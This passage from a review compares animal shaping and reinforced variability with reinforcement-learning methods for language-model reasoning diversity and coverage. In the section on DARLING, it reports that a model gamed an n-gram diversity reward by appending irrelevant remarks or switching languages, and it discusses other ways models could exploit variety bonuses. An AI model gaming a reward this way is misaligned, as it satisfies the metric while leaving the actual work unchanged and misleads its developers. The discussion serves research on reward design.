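reward = 1 − 0.25 × (group size − rank) / group size

This gives about 0.75 for the most probable attempt and about 1 for the least probable.

The discount affects a proof's advantage only when at least two proofs in the group are correct. If only one is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the discount, so the proof has the same advantage whether it was likely or not. If 31 of 32 are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, and the most probable proof, with a reward of 0.75, has a negative advantage. In such groups, correctness does not determine the direction of each proof's update, although He and colleagues write that it still does.

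During one pass through 9,600 theorems, each version of the training solved the following number at least once:

| Training | Updates per batch | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, stronger pull toward the starting model | 2 | 8,008 |
| Rarity reward, stronger pull | 1 | 8,023 |
| Rarity reward, stronger pull | 2 | 8,065 |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions with two updates, which differ only in the reward. The version with the rarity reward solved 57 more theorems than the one without it and 205 more than ordinary GRPO, so the other changes contributed more of the gain, at least in this run. He et al. suggest that the first update pushes common proofs up to the clipping limit, so the second acts on rare ones. However, Jin et al. found that extra updates made entropy fall faster, so the effect of extra updates seems to depend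 on the setting.

The number of unique proofs fell and then recovered under the rarity reward with two updates, but declined steadily in the other versions. The rarity reward improved coverage with many attempts but slightly reduced accuracy with only one or two attempts.

In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the model trained with the rarity reward solved 88.8 percent of 200 held-out theorems within 128 attempts. A model that other developers had trained from the same starting point with GRPO solved 87.5 percent. On miniF2F, a standard test, the rarity-reward model solved 50.6 percent and the other model solved 51.2 percent. Each model led on one test by a small margin, and the scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.9 points across trials, so neither model was clearly better overall.

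### Bonuses for answers seldom tried

Most math competition problems, unlike theorems, have one correct final answer. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded variety in these final answers. They first compared GRPO training with drawing the same number of answers from the base model. The model in training solved problems faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of them.

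Training also made the model give fewer different answers to problems it had not yet solved. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all wrong does not change the model, so Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spread from solved problems to unsolved ones.

Their first remedy counts how often each final answer to a problem has appeared during training. If an answer has appeared N times, its bonus is 1/√N, which is 1 for the first appearance, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. The training program multiplies the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model, and adds the result to the answer's advantage. Counting is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even with many samples.

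On a problem with one correct answer, such a bonus mostly rewards wrong answers that the model has seldom tried. Trying these answers is useful while any of them might be right, but repeating one that the checking program has rejected reveals nothing. Song and colleagues think this is why the plain bonus helped the model solve more training problems without consistently improving its test scores. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a related danger, in which GRPO reinforces failed answers when the reward has several levels instead of two.

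Song and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a positive signal the first three times it appears, no signal the fourth time and a negative signal after that. With a constant of 1, used for the easier of their two problem sets, the first appearance gets no signal and every later one gets a penalty. They turned the term off when all the answers in a group were correct, because it would push the model away from the right answer.

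This version resembles extinction, because wrong answers the model has often given become less likely even when every answer in the group is wrong. Similarly, Malia's trainers stopped rewarding any behavior that had earned her fish in earlier shows.

A third version ignores history and penalizes repetition within a group. If three of eight answers agree, each of the three has two duplicates, so it gets a penalty of 2/8, which is then multiplied by the same small factor.

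The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on each problem set and repeated every run three times. The table shows percentages averaged over the four combinations of model and problem set, at each method's best point in training and at the end.

| Training | Best pass@1 | Best pass@32 | Final pass@1 | Final pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9 | 55.0 | 29.8 | 48.3 |
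| Bonus for rare answers | 30.7 | 55.2 | 30.1 | 49.4 |
| Bonus minus the group's average | 31.4 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 49.4 |
| Bonus minus a constant | 32.5 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| Penalty for repeats in a group | 31.8 | 54.9 | 31.5 | 51.0 |

All five methods reach almost the same peak pass@32, but by the end of training GRPO has lost nearly seven points of coverage and the penalty for repeats has lost about four. Stopping GRPO at the right time would have kept most of that coverage without any bonus. The gain in accuracy is harder to get by stopping early, since subtracting a constant raised even the peak pass@1 by 1.6 points.

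The penalty for repeats raised the average number of different final answers in a sample of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems, but the number stayed at 2.3 on solved problems.

Song and colleagues also describe how each rule could fail. A model could earn a large historical bonus by filling a whole group with its least-tried answer, just as Blough's pigeons could earn food several times in a row by repeating a neglected gap between pecks. It could avoid the penalty for repeats by giving the same eight answers every time the problem came up, like a pigeon that rotates through a fixed list of responses under a lag schedule.

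### Different methods or different words

How well a variety score works depends on what it counts as a difference. The rarity reward for proofs uses the probability of the whole text, which depends on wording as well as method. Suppose a model solves a quadratic equation by completing the square 90 percent of the time and by factoring the other 10 percent. If it chooses evenly among "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" at ten points when completing the square, each version of that solution has a probability below one in a million. If it always words the factoring solution the same way, that text has a probability of 10 percent. The reward would then treat completing the square as the rarer method.

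Counting final answers avoids this problem, but a model could then reason exactly as before and just write an unusual number at the end. Song and colleagues therefore leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that the update changes only the reasoning before the answer.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to judge whether two answers differ in meaning. Their method, DARLING, pays

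reward = quality × share of the other answers in the group that differ from this one

In mathematics, an answer's quality is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, but seven use one method and the eighth uses another. Each answer that uses the common method differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1/7, or about 0.14. The eighth answer differs from all the others, so its reward is 1. The average reward is 0.25, and training makes the common method less likely because it scores below that average, and the rare method more likely because it scores above. If the reward were correctness alone, all eight answers would score the same and GRPO would get no learning signal from this group.

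On open-ended requests, where another model scored quality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.28 distinct answers before training and 2.08 after training with GRPO. It gave 3.53 with the rarity reward from the proof experiments and 5.49 with DARLING. The answers after DARLING training also had the highest quality, winning 55 percent of comparisons against a reference model's answers, while GRPO's won 49 percent.

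The classifier that counted distinct answers in the test was trained on the same human judgments as the one used in the model's training, so the model may partly have learned what this kind of classifier treats as different. The diversity result also depends partly on DARLING's removal of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the division restored, DARLING's count of distinct answers fell to 3.35, though GRPO without the division reached only 2.28.

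In mathematics, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | None | not comparable | 50.2 |
| 4 billion parameters | GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| 14 billion parameters | None | 19.3 | 55.3 |
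| 14 billion parameters | GRPO | 32.2 | 60.0 |
| 14 billion parameters | DARLING | 36.1 | 70.2 |

(The paper gives two different sets of pass@1 scores for the untrained smaller model. It also states the larger model's gain in pass@1 as 1.9 points, but its scores for the individual tests give 3.9.)

These gains in coverage are much larger than those from counting final answers, and models trained with DARLING end well above the untrained models. Rewarding different methods may work better for increasing coverage, but the two studies also differ in their models, problems and numbers of attempts. Three of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so solving one more or one fewer changes a score by over three points.

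Li and colleagues also tried a simpler measure of diversity, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. With this measure, quality on open-ended requests was about as high as with DARLING, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. In mathematics, accuracy was 22.5 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for GRPO.

The model easily raised the score by adding remarks after its final answer about how hard the problem was, what it had learned and how it would rate its own work. In other cases, it wrote in a different language. Suppose a solution has 200 four-word sequences, of which 40 are unique, for a score of 0.2. Adding 200 unique sequences of irrelevant text raises the score to 240/400, or 0.6. The reward triples without any change to the solution, because the program that verifies solutions checks only the final answer.

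Animal trainers face the same difficulty. Those working with the dolphins in Honduras addressed it with a rule that failed any chain beginning with an old behavior. A classifier is a more flexible version of that rule, but it makes mistakes. DARLING's classifier for open-ended requests agreed with human judgments 78 percent of the time, and its classifier for mathematics agreed with another language model's labels 89 percent of the time. That model was told to count two solutions as different if they shared an approach but differed in an important step, so DARLING's variety in mathematics is not only a variety of methods.

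### Paying a group for its best answer

A developer can also reward coverage directly. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, divide a model's answers into groups of k and pay every answer in a group 1 if at least one is correct. To avoid the noise of forming groups at random, they calculate the average result over all possible groups. For eight answers and k = 4, their formula gives these advantages:

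| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Pass@4 training, correct | Pass@4 training, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | 0 |

With six correct answers, every possible group of four contains at least one correct answer, so the model learns nothing more from the problem. Training then concentrates on harder problems.

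The advantages depend only on how many answers are correct, so two correct answers get the same advantage whether they use one method or two. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises the chance of at least one success in k attempts by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. In the example with A, B and C, p is 0.7, so training for pass@4 multiplies every logit change by 0.108 (again leaving out the division by the standard deviation). All the changes keep their direction, so B still loses probability to A, but more slowly.

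Pass@k training can still reward variety when a model cannot distinguish problems that need different methods. Suppose half of a set of similar-looking problems require one method and half another. A model that always uses the first method solves 50 percent of them, however many attempts it gets. A model that chooses either method with equal probability on each attempt solves an average of 50 percent on the first attempt, but 94 percent within four. The two models receive the same average reward under ordinary training, but the second receives much more under pass@4 training.

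The measurements by Chen and colleagues fit this account. Wrong answers became more varied under pass@k training, and entropy stayed higher than under ordinary training. On a set of logic and number puzzles, they measured the following accuracy and pass@k, in percent:

| Training | 7B model, accuracy | 7B model, pass@k | 32B model, accuracy | 32B model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
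| Ordinary | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The smaller model benefited greatly, but the larger one benefited very little. Much of the smaller model's gain came from code-breaking puzzles, where its accuracy was 1 percent after ordinary training and 97 percent after both phases. The larger model reached 96 percent on these puzzles with ordinary training alone. Pass@k training may therefore help most when a model would otherwise get stuck on a type of problem it rarely solves.

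### Chance instead of memory

A pigeon can satisfy an easy lag schedule by remembering its last few sequences and choosing another. A language model cannot do this within a group, because the sampling program draws each answer independently. If a model had eight equally likely answers to a problem, a group of eight samples would contain 5.3 different answers on average, and would contain all eight about once in 400 groups. A bird that rotated through eight sequences would produce all of them in every eight trials. To average seven different answers per group, the model would need about 26 equally likely ones.

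A model can therefore only approximate the rotation that Song and colleagues describe. It has to spread its probability over many answers, as a pigeon under lag 50 seems to do when there are too many sequences to remember.

A historical count doesn't give the model a memory either. The count exists only in the training program and affects the model through later updates, whereas a dolphin can avoid a movement seconds after making it. Developers can supply a memory by putting earlier answers into the prompt, but Li and colleagues cite studies in which this and other ways of prompting for variety often made answers worse.

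The model also shows that two rival accounts of variable behavior in pigeons can both be true of one learner. A random process selects each answer, as Neuringer proposes for animals, while reward strengthens or weakens particular answers, as Machado proposes. Choices that look random are therefore not evidence against Machado's account, frequency-dependent selection.

A more serious difference is that a language model's answers must also be correct. Most lag schedules reinforce any sequence that is new enough, and even Mook's extra condition was easy to meet. A reward can't favor one correct answer over another until the model finds correct answers. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, only about 0.3 percent of groups of eight attempts contain at least two correct answers.

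When a group contains no correct answers, multiplying quality by diversity gives every answer a reward of zero, as does pass@k training. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify such groups as a reason why ordinary RLVR does not extend coverage. Across five models, RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points from its level before training. Their remedy is to supply worked solutions from a teacher instead of rewarding variety.

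Bonuses added to the advantage still affect these groups. Song and colleagues trained Llama on 996 problems that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Llama solved more of these problems during training with their methods than with GRPO, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve test scores, with or without a bonus.

A yoked control, with the same bonuses assigned to answers at random, would strengthen the case for these rewards, because even random rewards can change a model's entropy when clipping is active. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test. Pass@k training rewards some wrong answers for being in a successful group, so the researchers reversed the reward for 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong answers in ordinary training. Performance fell further as the share rose, so rewarding wrong answers at random cannot explain the benefit of pass@k training.

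## Can shaping give an animal behavior it did not have?

Shaping can make an animal do things it has never done before, such as pressing a lever harder than it ever has. How new this behavior is depends on which of at least four meanings of "new" is used.

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| New frequency | A pigeon that rarely pecked LRRL now does so on most trials |
| New form of a familiar movement | A rat presses a lever harder than before |
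| New combination | A pigeon pushes a box into place and climbs onto it, having learned each act separately |
| Unprecedented form | An animal makes a movement that nobody has seen it, or its species, make |

Experiments provide good evidence that shaping can produce new frequencies of a behavior and, within limits, new forms of it. The evidence for new combinations of behaviors is fairly persuasive, though it comes from only a few pigeons. The evidence for forms the animal had never shown before is weak, partly because researchers seldom know everything an animal did before training.

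### How a rising requirement changes behavior

The usual account of shaping goes back to Skinner's idea of the operant. In a 1935 passage that Neuringer quotes, Skinner wrote that the rate of lever pressing changes lawfully, but individual presses come at random from the whole class of presses.

If the trainer feeds the rat only for the harder of these presses, the rat comes to press harder on average. Its presses still vary around the new average, so some are harder than almost any it made before, and the trainer can reward those next.

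Suppose the force of a rat's presses follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 10 grams and a standard deviation of 2 grams. Only about one press in 3.5 million would reach 20 grams, which is too rare for a trainer to wait for. Instead, the trainer gives food only for presses of at least 12 grams, then 15, then 18. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that at each stage the rat's average moves to the average force of the presses that earned food. The table compares a rat whose presses stay equally variable with one whose standard deviation halves after each stage.

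| Required force | Average force, steady variation | Presses that earn food | Average force, shrinking variation | Presses that earn food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 grams | 10.0 grams | 16% | 10.0 grams | 16% |
| 15 grams | 13.1 grams | 16% | 13.1 grams | 3% |
| 18 grams | 16.1 grams | 17% | 15.4 grams | fewer than 1 in 10 million |

After the third stage, the first rat presses with an average force of 19.1 grams, and about a third of its presses reach 20 grams. The second rat never gets past the third stage. It presses much harder than it used to, but so consistently that it almost never reaches 18 grams.

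A more patient trainer would not solve this problem. Suppose the trainer always sets the requirement one standard deviation above the rat's current average, so that 16 percent of presses earn food at every stage. The second rat's average then rises by 3.05 grams, then 1.53, then 0.76 and so on. These increases never total more than 6.1 grams, so the rat keeps earning food but never averages more than 16.1 grams.

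Real animals need not become so uniform. *The Further Analysis of Catania's Concept of the Operant* (Zhang, 2014) describes a theory in which most responses fall within the rewarded range but a few persist outside it. Shaping can continue if some of those few are closer to the trainer's goal than the rewarded range is.

### Where the variation comes from

An animal's behavior varies somewhat before any training, and how much it varies depends on the movement and the animal. In a 1990 experiment, Morgan and Neuringer found that rats varied least when they pulled trapezes, more when they pushed keys, and most when they pressed levers. Rewarding variation increased it in all three cases.

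In 1992, Neuringer and Huntley compared two-month-old and ten-month-old rats. The younger rats varied their sequences more when food did not depend on variation. Under a lag 4 schedule, both groups became more variable and the difference disappeared.

When a trainer raises the requirement, responses that used to earn food no longer do, and animals usually vary their behavior more when reward stops. Neuringer has suggested that animals may also learn to vary, as well as to repeat what works, because trainers reward a series of different responses during shaping. If he is right, trainers might get better results by rewarding variation deliberately.

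Variation is most useful in the direction of the goal. In experiments on human arm movements, people learned faster if their movements initially varied more in the way the task required. Training also changed how their movements varied to fit the task better. For the rat, variation in how hard it presses matters more than variation in which paw it uses.

### Rewarding variation to reach a hard target

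If shaping stalls for lack of variation, rewarding variation should help an animal find a response it rarely makes. Neuringer first tested whether the same food could both maintain variation and strengthen one response. His pigeons had learned to vary four-peck sequences under a lag 5 schedule. He then always gave food for one of the 16 sequences, such as LRRR, and never for another, such as RLLL. The other 14 still had to meet the lag requirement. The first sequence soon became more common than any other, and the second became rarer. When he swapped the rules for these two sequences, their frequencies changed accordingly.

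Rewarding variation could also interfere with learning a target. In other experiments from the same 1993 series, the animals quickly learned an easy target such as LLLL but did not learn LLLR. An animal that earns plenty of food by varying gains little from settling on one sequence. Neuringer therefore made food for variation gradually rarer while always rewarding the target. With this method, animals learned RRLR, an even harder target. A control group rewarded only for the target never learned it.

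Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) tested whether the benefit came from the variation or just from the extra food. All their rats got food whenever they produced a target sequence, and the hardest target was RLLRL. One group could also earn food about once a minute for sufficiently varied sequences. A second group could earn food equally often for any sequence, and a third got food only for the target.

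Only the rats rewarded for variation learned RLLRL. Extra food kept the second group pressing at a high rate, but those rats showed little or no learning of the sequence. The third group rarely produced it, earned little food and eventually stopped responding.

Variation matters for this target because RLLRL requires the rat to change levers three times. A rat that starts equally often on either lever and changes levers after 10 percent of its presses will produce RLLRL about once in 2,200 trials on average. A rat that changes after half its presses will produce it once in 32. The first rat may give up before it earns any food for the target, whereas the second will probably earn some within its first few dozen trials.

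Grunow and Neuringer later required different amounts of variety from four groups of rats that were also learning a hard target sequence of lever presses. The more variety the schedule required, the faster the rats learned. But the target sequences were hard because they were rare. The rats could already press both levers, and random pressing would eventually have produced the sequences, so these experiments mainly show a change in how often the rats produced them.

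### People, hens and possums

Later experiments often failed to find this benefit. Maes and van der Goot (2006) asked students to find a sequence of six presses on two keys, 211212, which had been one of the rarest in a pilot study. Students rewarded only for this sequence were the most likely to learn it.

*Reinforced Behavioral Variability in Humans* (Doolan and Bizo, 2013) got the same result with a procedure closer to the one used with rats. It assigned 13 students to each of three groups and used points rather than food as the reinforcer. By the end of the session, eight students in the target-only group were producing the target on at least 90 percent of trials, compared with two in each of the other groups.

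The target may have been too easy to find. Someone pressing at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of producing 211212 at least once in a full session of 360 trials. The students' main difficulty was probably recognizing the target once they had produced it. They had been told to find out what a "correct" sequence was, so a point for some other sequence would have been misleading.

Longer targets gave different results in *Behavioural Variability and Sequence Learning Across Species* (Doolan, 2020). Rewarding only the target worked better for six-digit sequences when people could not see what they had entered. Rewarding variation as well as the target worked better for nine-digit sequences and made no difference for 12-digit ones.

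This pattern makes sense if variation helps only with targets of medium difficulty, because people find easy targets without it and even a highly variable person will miss a target that is too rare. With two keys and 360 trials, random pressing would have about a 50 percent chance of producing a nine-digit target at least once, but only about an 8 percent chance of producing a 12-digit one. The session lengths in Doolan's experiments may have been different, but the general point would still hold.

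Two other experiments with people did find a benefit. Hansson and Neuringer (2018), in *Reinforcement of variability facilitates learning in humans*, found that students playing a computer game were more likely to learn a difficult sequence if they also earned rewards for variation. Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of variability requirements on difficult sequence learning*, gave 20 students two difficult five-response target sequences. The other 30 possible sequences earned rewards under a rule that required either variation or repetition. Control participants earned rewards for those sequences with the same probability but without either requirement.

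Greater variability helped students learn the targets whether or not the rule had required it. So even if missed rewards cause some of the variation under a lag schedule, as Nergaard and Holth argue, that variation can still help learning.

Results from other animals are less encouraging. *Reinforced Behavioral Variability and Sequence Learning Across Species*, presented by Doolan, Bizo and McEwan at a conference in 2012, reported that 18 hens and six possums were more likely to learn target sequences when variation also earned food. Doolan's later thesis found that most of the differences were not statistically significant. For hens, rewarding variation worked better than rewarding any sequence only in the first of five phases, when the target was RLL. It had no clear advantage in the last phase, when the target was RLLRL, which only the rats rewarded for variation had learned.

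The possum experiment divided only six animals into three groups, so it could have missed even a large benefit. The hens' results are harder to dismiss, and Doolan concludes that the result with rats does not readily generalize to other species or tasks. Rewarding variation can help an animal find a rare response, but it does not reliably teach that response.

### Changing a bird's calls

Pecking sequences only combine the same two pecks, so they cannot show whether reward changes the form of a movement. A budgerigar's call is a better test because its pitch, loudness and pattern can change continuously.

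In *Differential vocalization in budgerigars*, Manabe, Kawashima and Staddon (1995) trained three birds to make a high call when they saw one color and a low call when they saw another. An automatic system recognized the calls, and the researchers gradually changed which ones earned food. In *Vocal learning in Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) using food reward*, Manabe and Dooling (1995) compared each call with a stored recording and rewarded birds when the match was close enough. Within days, this changed the loudness and pattern of contact calls, the short whistles budgerigars make when separated from one another. In 1997, Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland rewarded budgerigars for varying their calls, and the birds altered and recombined calls they already made.

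These birds changed familiar calls, but a later attempt to shape one call into another mostly failed. Seki and colleagues (2018) made a series of sounds that changed step by step from one of a bird's own contact calls into another. The birds got food for matching each sound closely enough. They easily matched the two original calls but had much more trouble with the sounds in between. After extensive training, one bird produced calls only modestly similar to the intermediate sounds.

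The steps between sounds were small, but they may still have been too large for the bird. A budgerigar may vary its calls slightly around each familiar pattern without ever producing a call halfway between two patterns, which would leave the trainer with nothing to reward. Budgerigars may still be able to learn such sounds despite this failure, because they imitate the calls of other budgerigars throughout adulthood. Food reward may be a poor way to teach them.

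### Combining separately trained behavior

An animal can also do something new by combining behaviors it learned at different times. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) summarizes experiments in which Epstein and his colleagues gave pigeons a problem once used with chimpanzees. A toy banana hung out of reach, and a box stood elsewhere in the chamber. The bird had to push the box under the banana, climb onto the box and peck the banana.

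Three birds had learned to push the box toward a green spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck the banana. They had also learned not to jump or fly at the banana. In the test, each bird first seemed confused and turned back and forth between the box and the banana. It then pushed the box toward the banana, stopped near it, climbed up and pecked. This took one or two minutes.

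Birds without all of this training did much worse:

- Birds that had learned to peck but not to climb did not manage to climb, even when the banana hung directly above the box.
- Birds that could climb and peck but had not learned to push did not push the box.
- Birds that had learned to push, but not toward a target, pushed it aimlessly. One of them eventually solved the problem after 14 minutes.
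- A bird that had not learned to stop jumping and flying at the banana did so for several minutes and solved the problem after about seven.

Epstein later tried a harder version with a single pigeon that had separately learned to push a box toward targets, open a door, climb onto a fixed box and peck the banana. The training for pushing took about 12 hours and is a good example of shaping. The trainer first rewarded aimless pushes, then pecks at the green spot. The box then moved along a thin wire with the spot at one end, so that the bird could learn to look at the spot and push toward it. Finally, the trainer removed the wire and gradually increased the distance. The remaining training took about 16 hours.

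In the test, the box stood behind the closed door, and the banana hung 41 centimeters above the floor on the other side of the chamber. The bird stretched toward the banana, then pecked the door open after about ten seconds. It went back and forth between the door and the banana until, at 107 seconds, it began to push the box out. Halfway across the chamber, it climbed onto the box but could not reach the banana. It got down, pushed the box past the banana and back again several times, then climbed up and pecked the banana after 237 seconds.

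The bird got no food for the intermediate steps, so reward could not have shaped the sequence during the test. Epstein explains the sequence by how each action changed what the bird saw. The banana and the box resembled objects that had prompted different actions in training, so those actions competed at first. When one failed, others that had worked before became more likely. Pushing the box toward the banana also made the scene resemble the one in which the bird had learned to climb, which made climbing more likely.

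The comparison with untrained birds is the strongest evidence for this account, because the solution depended on which parts a bird had learned. The harder test is weaker evidence because Epstein made only one attempt with four behaviors. He also admits that a small accident could have prevented success, as the box could easily have got stuck behind the open door.

The solution was new to the birds, but Epstein had chosen the trained behaviors so that combining them would solve the problem. The experiments show that an animal can combine trained behaviors usefully without being rewarded for the combination, but they don't show how often this would happen among many behaviors that nobody had chosen to fit together.

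### Behavior nobody had seen

Neuringer writes that the porpoises in the 1969 study behaved in ways never before observed in any porpoise. This can be true only of Malia, because Hou did nothing new to her species. Even for Malia, the claim is based on what her trainers had seen, and wild dolphins may do many things that trainers never see.

Failing to observe a behavior is also weak evidence that an animal could not produce it. The rat in the force example would almost certainly never press with 20 grams of force while being observed, yet its muscles were strong enough from the start. Shaping could make such a press more likely by moving the rat's usual force closer to 20 grams, but no schedule could make the rat press harder than its body allowed.

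## Can reinforcement learning give a language model behavior it did not have?

Researchers can test a language model as it was before reinforcement learning even after they have trained it, which is impossible with an animal. They save a copy before training and let it attempt the same problems as the trained model hundreds of times. In most such comparisons, the trained model is right more often on a single attempt, but the earlier copy solves about as many problems, or more, when both get many attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mostly to make existing solutions more frequent. But in a few experiments, models learned to solve problems that they had failed in all 128 or 256 attempts before training. In those experiments, researchers first rewarded partial success or showed the model worked solutions.

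### Trained models and their base models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The mathematics models started from Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, and from Llama-3.1-8B. Most were trained with GRPO on grade-school and competition problems. The coding and image models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, so for them "base model" only means the model before RLVR. Both models in each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples, and usually 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem.

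The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then surpassed them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME24, the trained model initially led by nearly 30 points, but the base model eventually caught up. The pattern was the same on the coding and image tests.

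Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems, and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@256, training problems (%) | Pass@1, new problems (%) | Pass@256, new problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
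| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in coverage came later.

Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their claim that base models outperform trained ones on all benchmarks at large k. When they compared six training algorithms, all six trained models solved one to six more of the 500 MATH500 problems than the base model at k = 256. Three of the six also scored slightly above it on the 821 new problems. Such small differences suggest roughly equal coverage, at least after moderate training.

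The trained models mostly solved problems that their base models could also solve. On AIME24, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

### Why more attempts can reverse the ranking

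Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easier and harder problems. Before training, a model solves each easier problem with probability 0.2 and each harder one with probability 0.02. Training raises the probability to 0.8 for the easier problems but lowers it to 0.001 for the harder ones.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, problems solved | Trained model, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
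| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 32 | 74% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

After eight attempts, the trained model has solved nearly all the easier problems and almost none of the harder ones. The base model needs more attempts to solve the easier problems, but it has a realistic chance of solving the harder ones.

Training updates from easier problems can lower the model's chance of solving harder ones. In this example, only 15 percent of groups of eight would contain a correct answer to a harder problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses at large k occur mostly on problems the base model solves too rarely for training groups to reliably include a correct solution. In a study of 3,000 problems, the model no longer solved some of them after ordinary GRPO. A modified method preserved the rare solutions by training strongly only on problems with enough correct answers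 and keeping the model close to its original probabilities on the others.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this trade-off. It treats training as moving probability among strategies that a model uses across many problems. When different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. If that chance falls on the hardest problems, the base model overtakes the trained one at large k. But the proof assumes that training only changes the probabilities of existing strategies, so it doesn't show whether training can also create new ones.

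Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues took a model trained with reinforcement learning and raised its sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. This is another reason to doubt that entropy alone sets a model's limits, an idea that Cui and colleagues' entropy-performance curve might suggest.

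### Right answers from bad reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the model reached it by a lucky guess or other bad reasoning. Such answers cannot plausibly explain Yue and colleagues' coding results, because a program has to pass every test.

To check the mathematics results, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, after removing problems whose answers seemed easy to guess, they found at least one correct chain for five of six problems from the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four of six from the trained model.

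However, one of the paper's two examples of correct reasoning by the base model contains errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four listed items, and the correct answer is 73. The model should have solved 2,024 − 905 − 3X = 900. It wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, but the two mistakes canceled out, so it still got 73.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases change the conclusion. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method and counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged each solution several times.

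The base model again caught up when only final answers were graded. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after Qwen2.5's training data cutoff, so the base model could not have memorized the answers. The lead was less apparent on two easier tests, and the trained model did not improve on Minerva.

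The judge can make mistakes, but Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand, and the trained model still did well when a solution counted only if every judgment of it was favorable. Their results are good evidence that pass@k overstates how often a base model can reason its way to an answer, but weaker evidence that training created new reasoning, since a base model capable of a rare correct solution might not produce it even in 1,024 attempts.

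Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to make correct reasoning more common if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, if correct reasoning gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 30 percent, solutions with correct reasoning have a positive average advantage, even though the reward depends only on the answer. But GRPO can reinforce correct reasoning only if the model already produces it sometimes, so the proof is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that the ability was already present.

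### What counts as already present

In principle, a language model can write any text, because the softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution after an astronomically large number of attempts. Saying that a solution was "already in the base model" therefore means little without a limit on attempts. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, which is practical to test.

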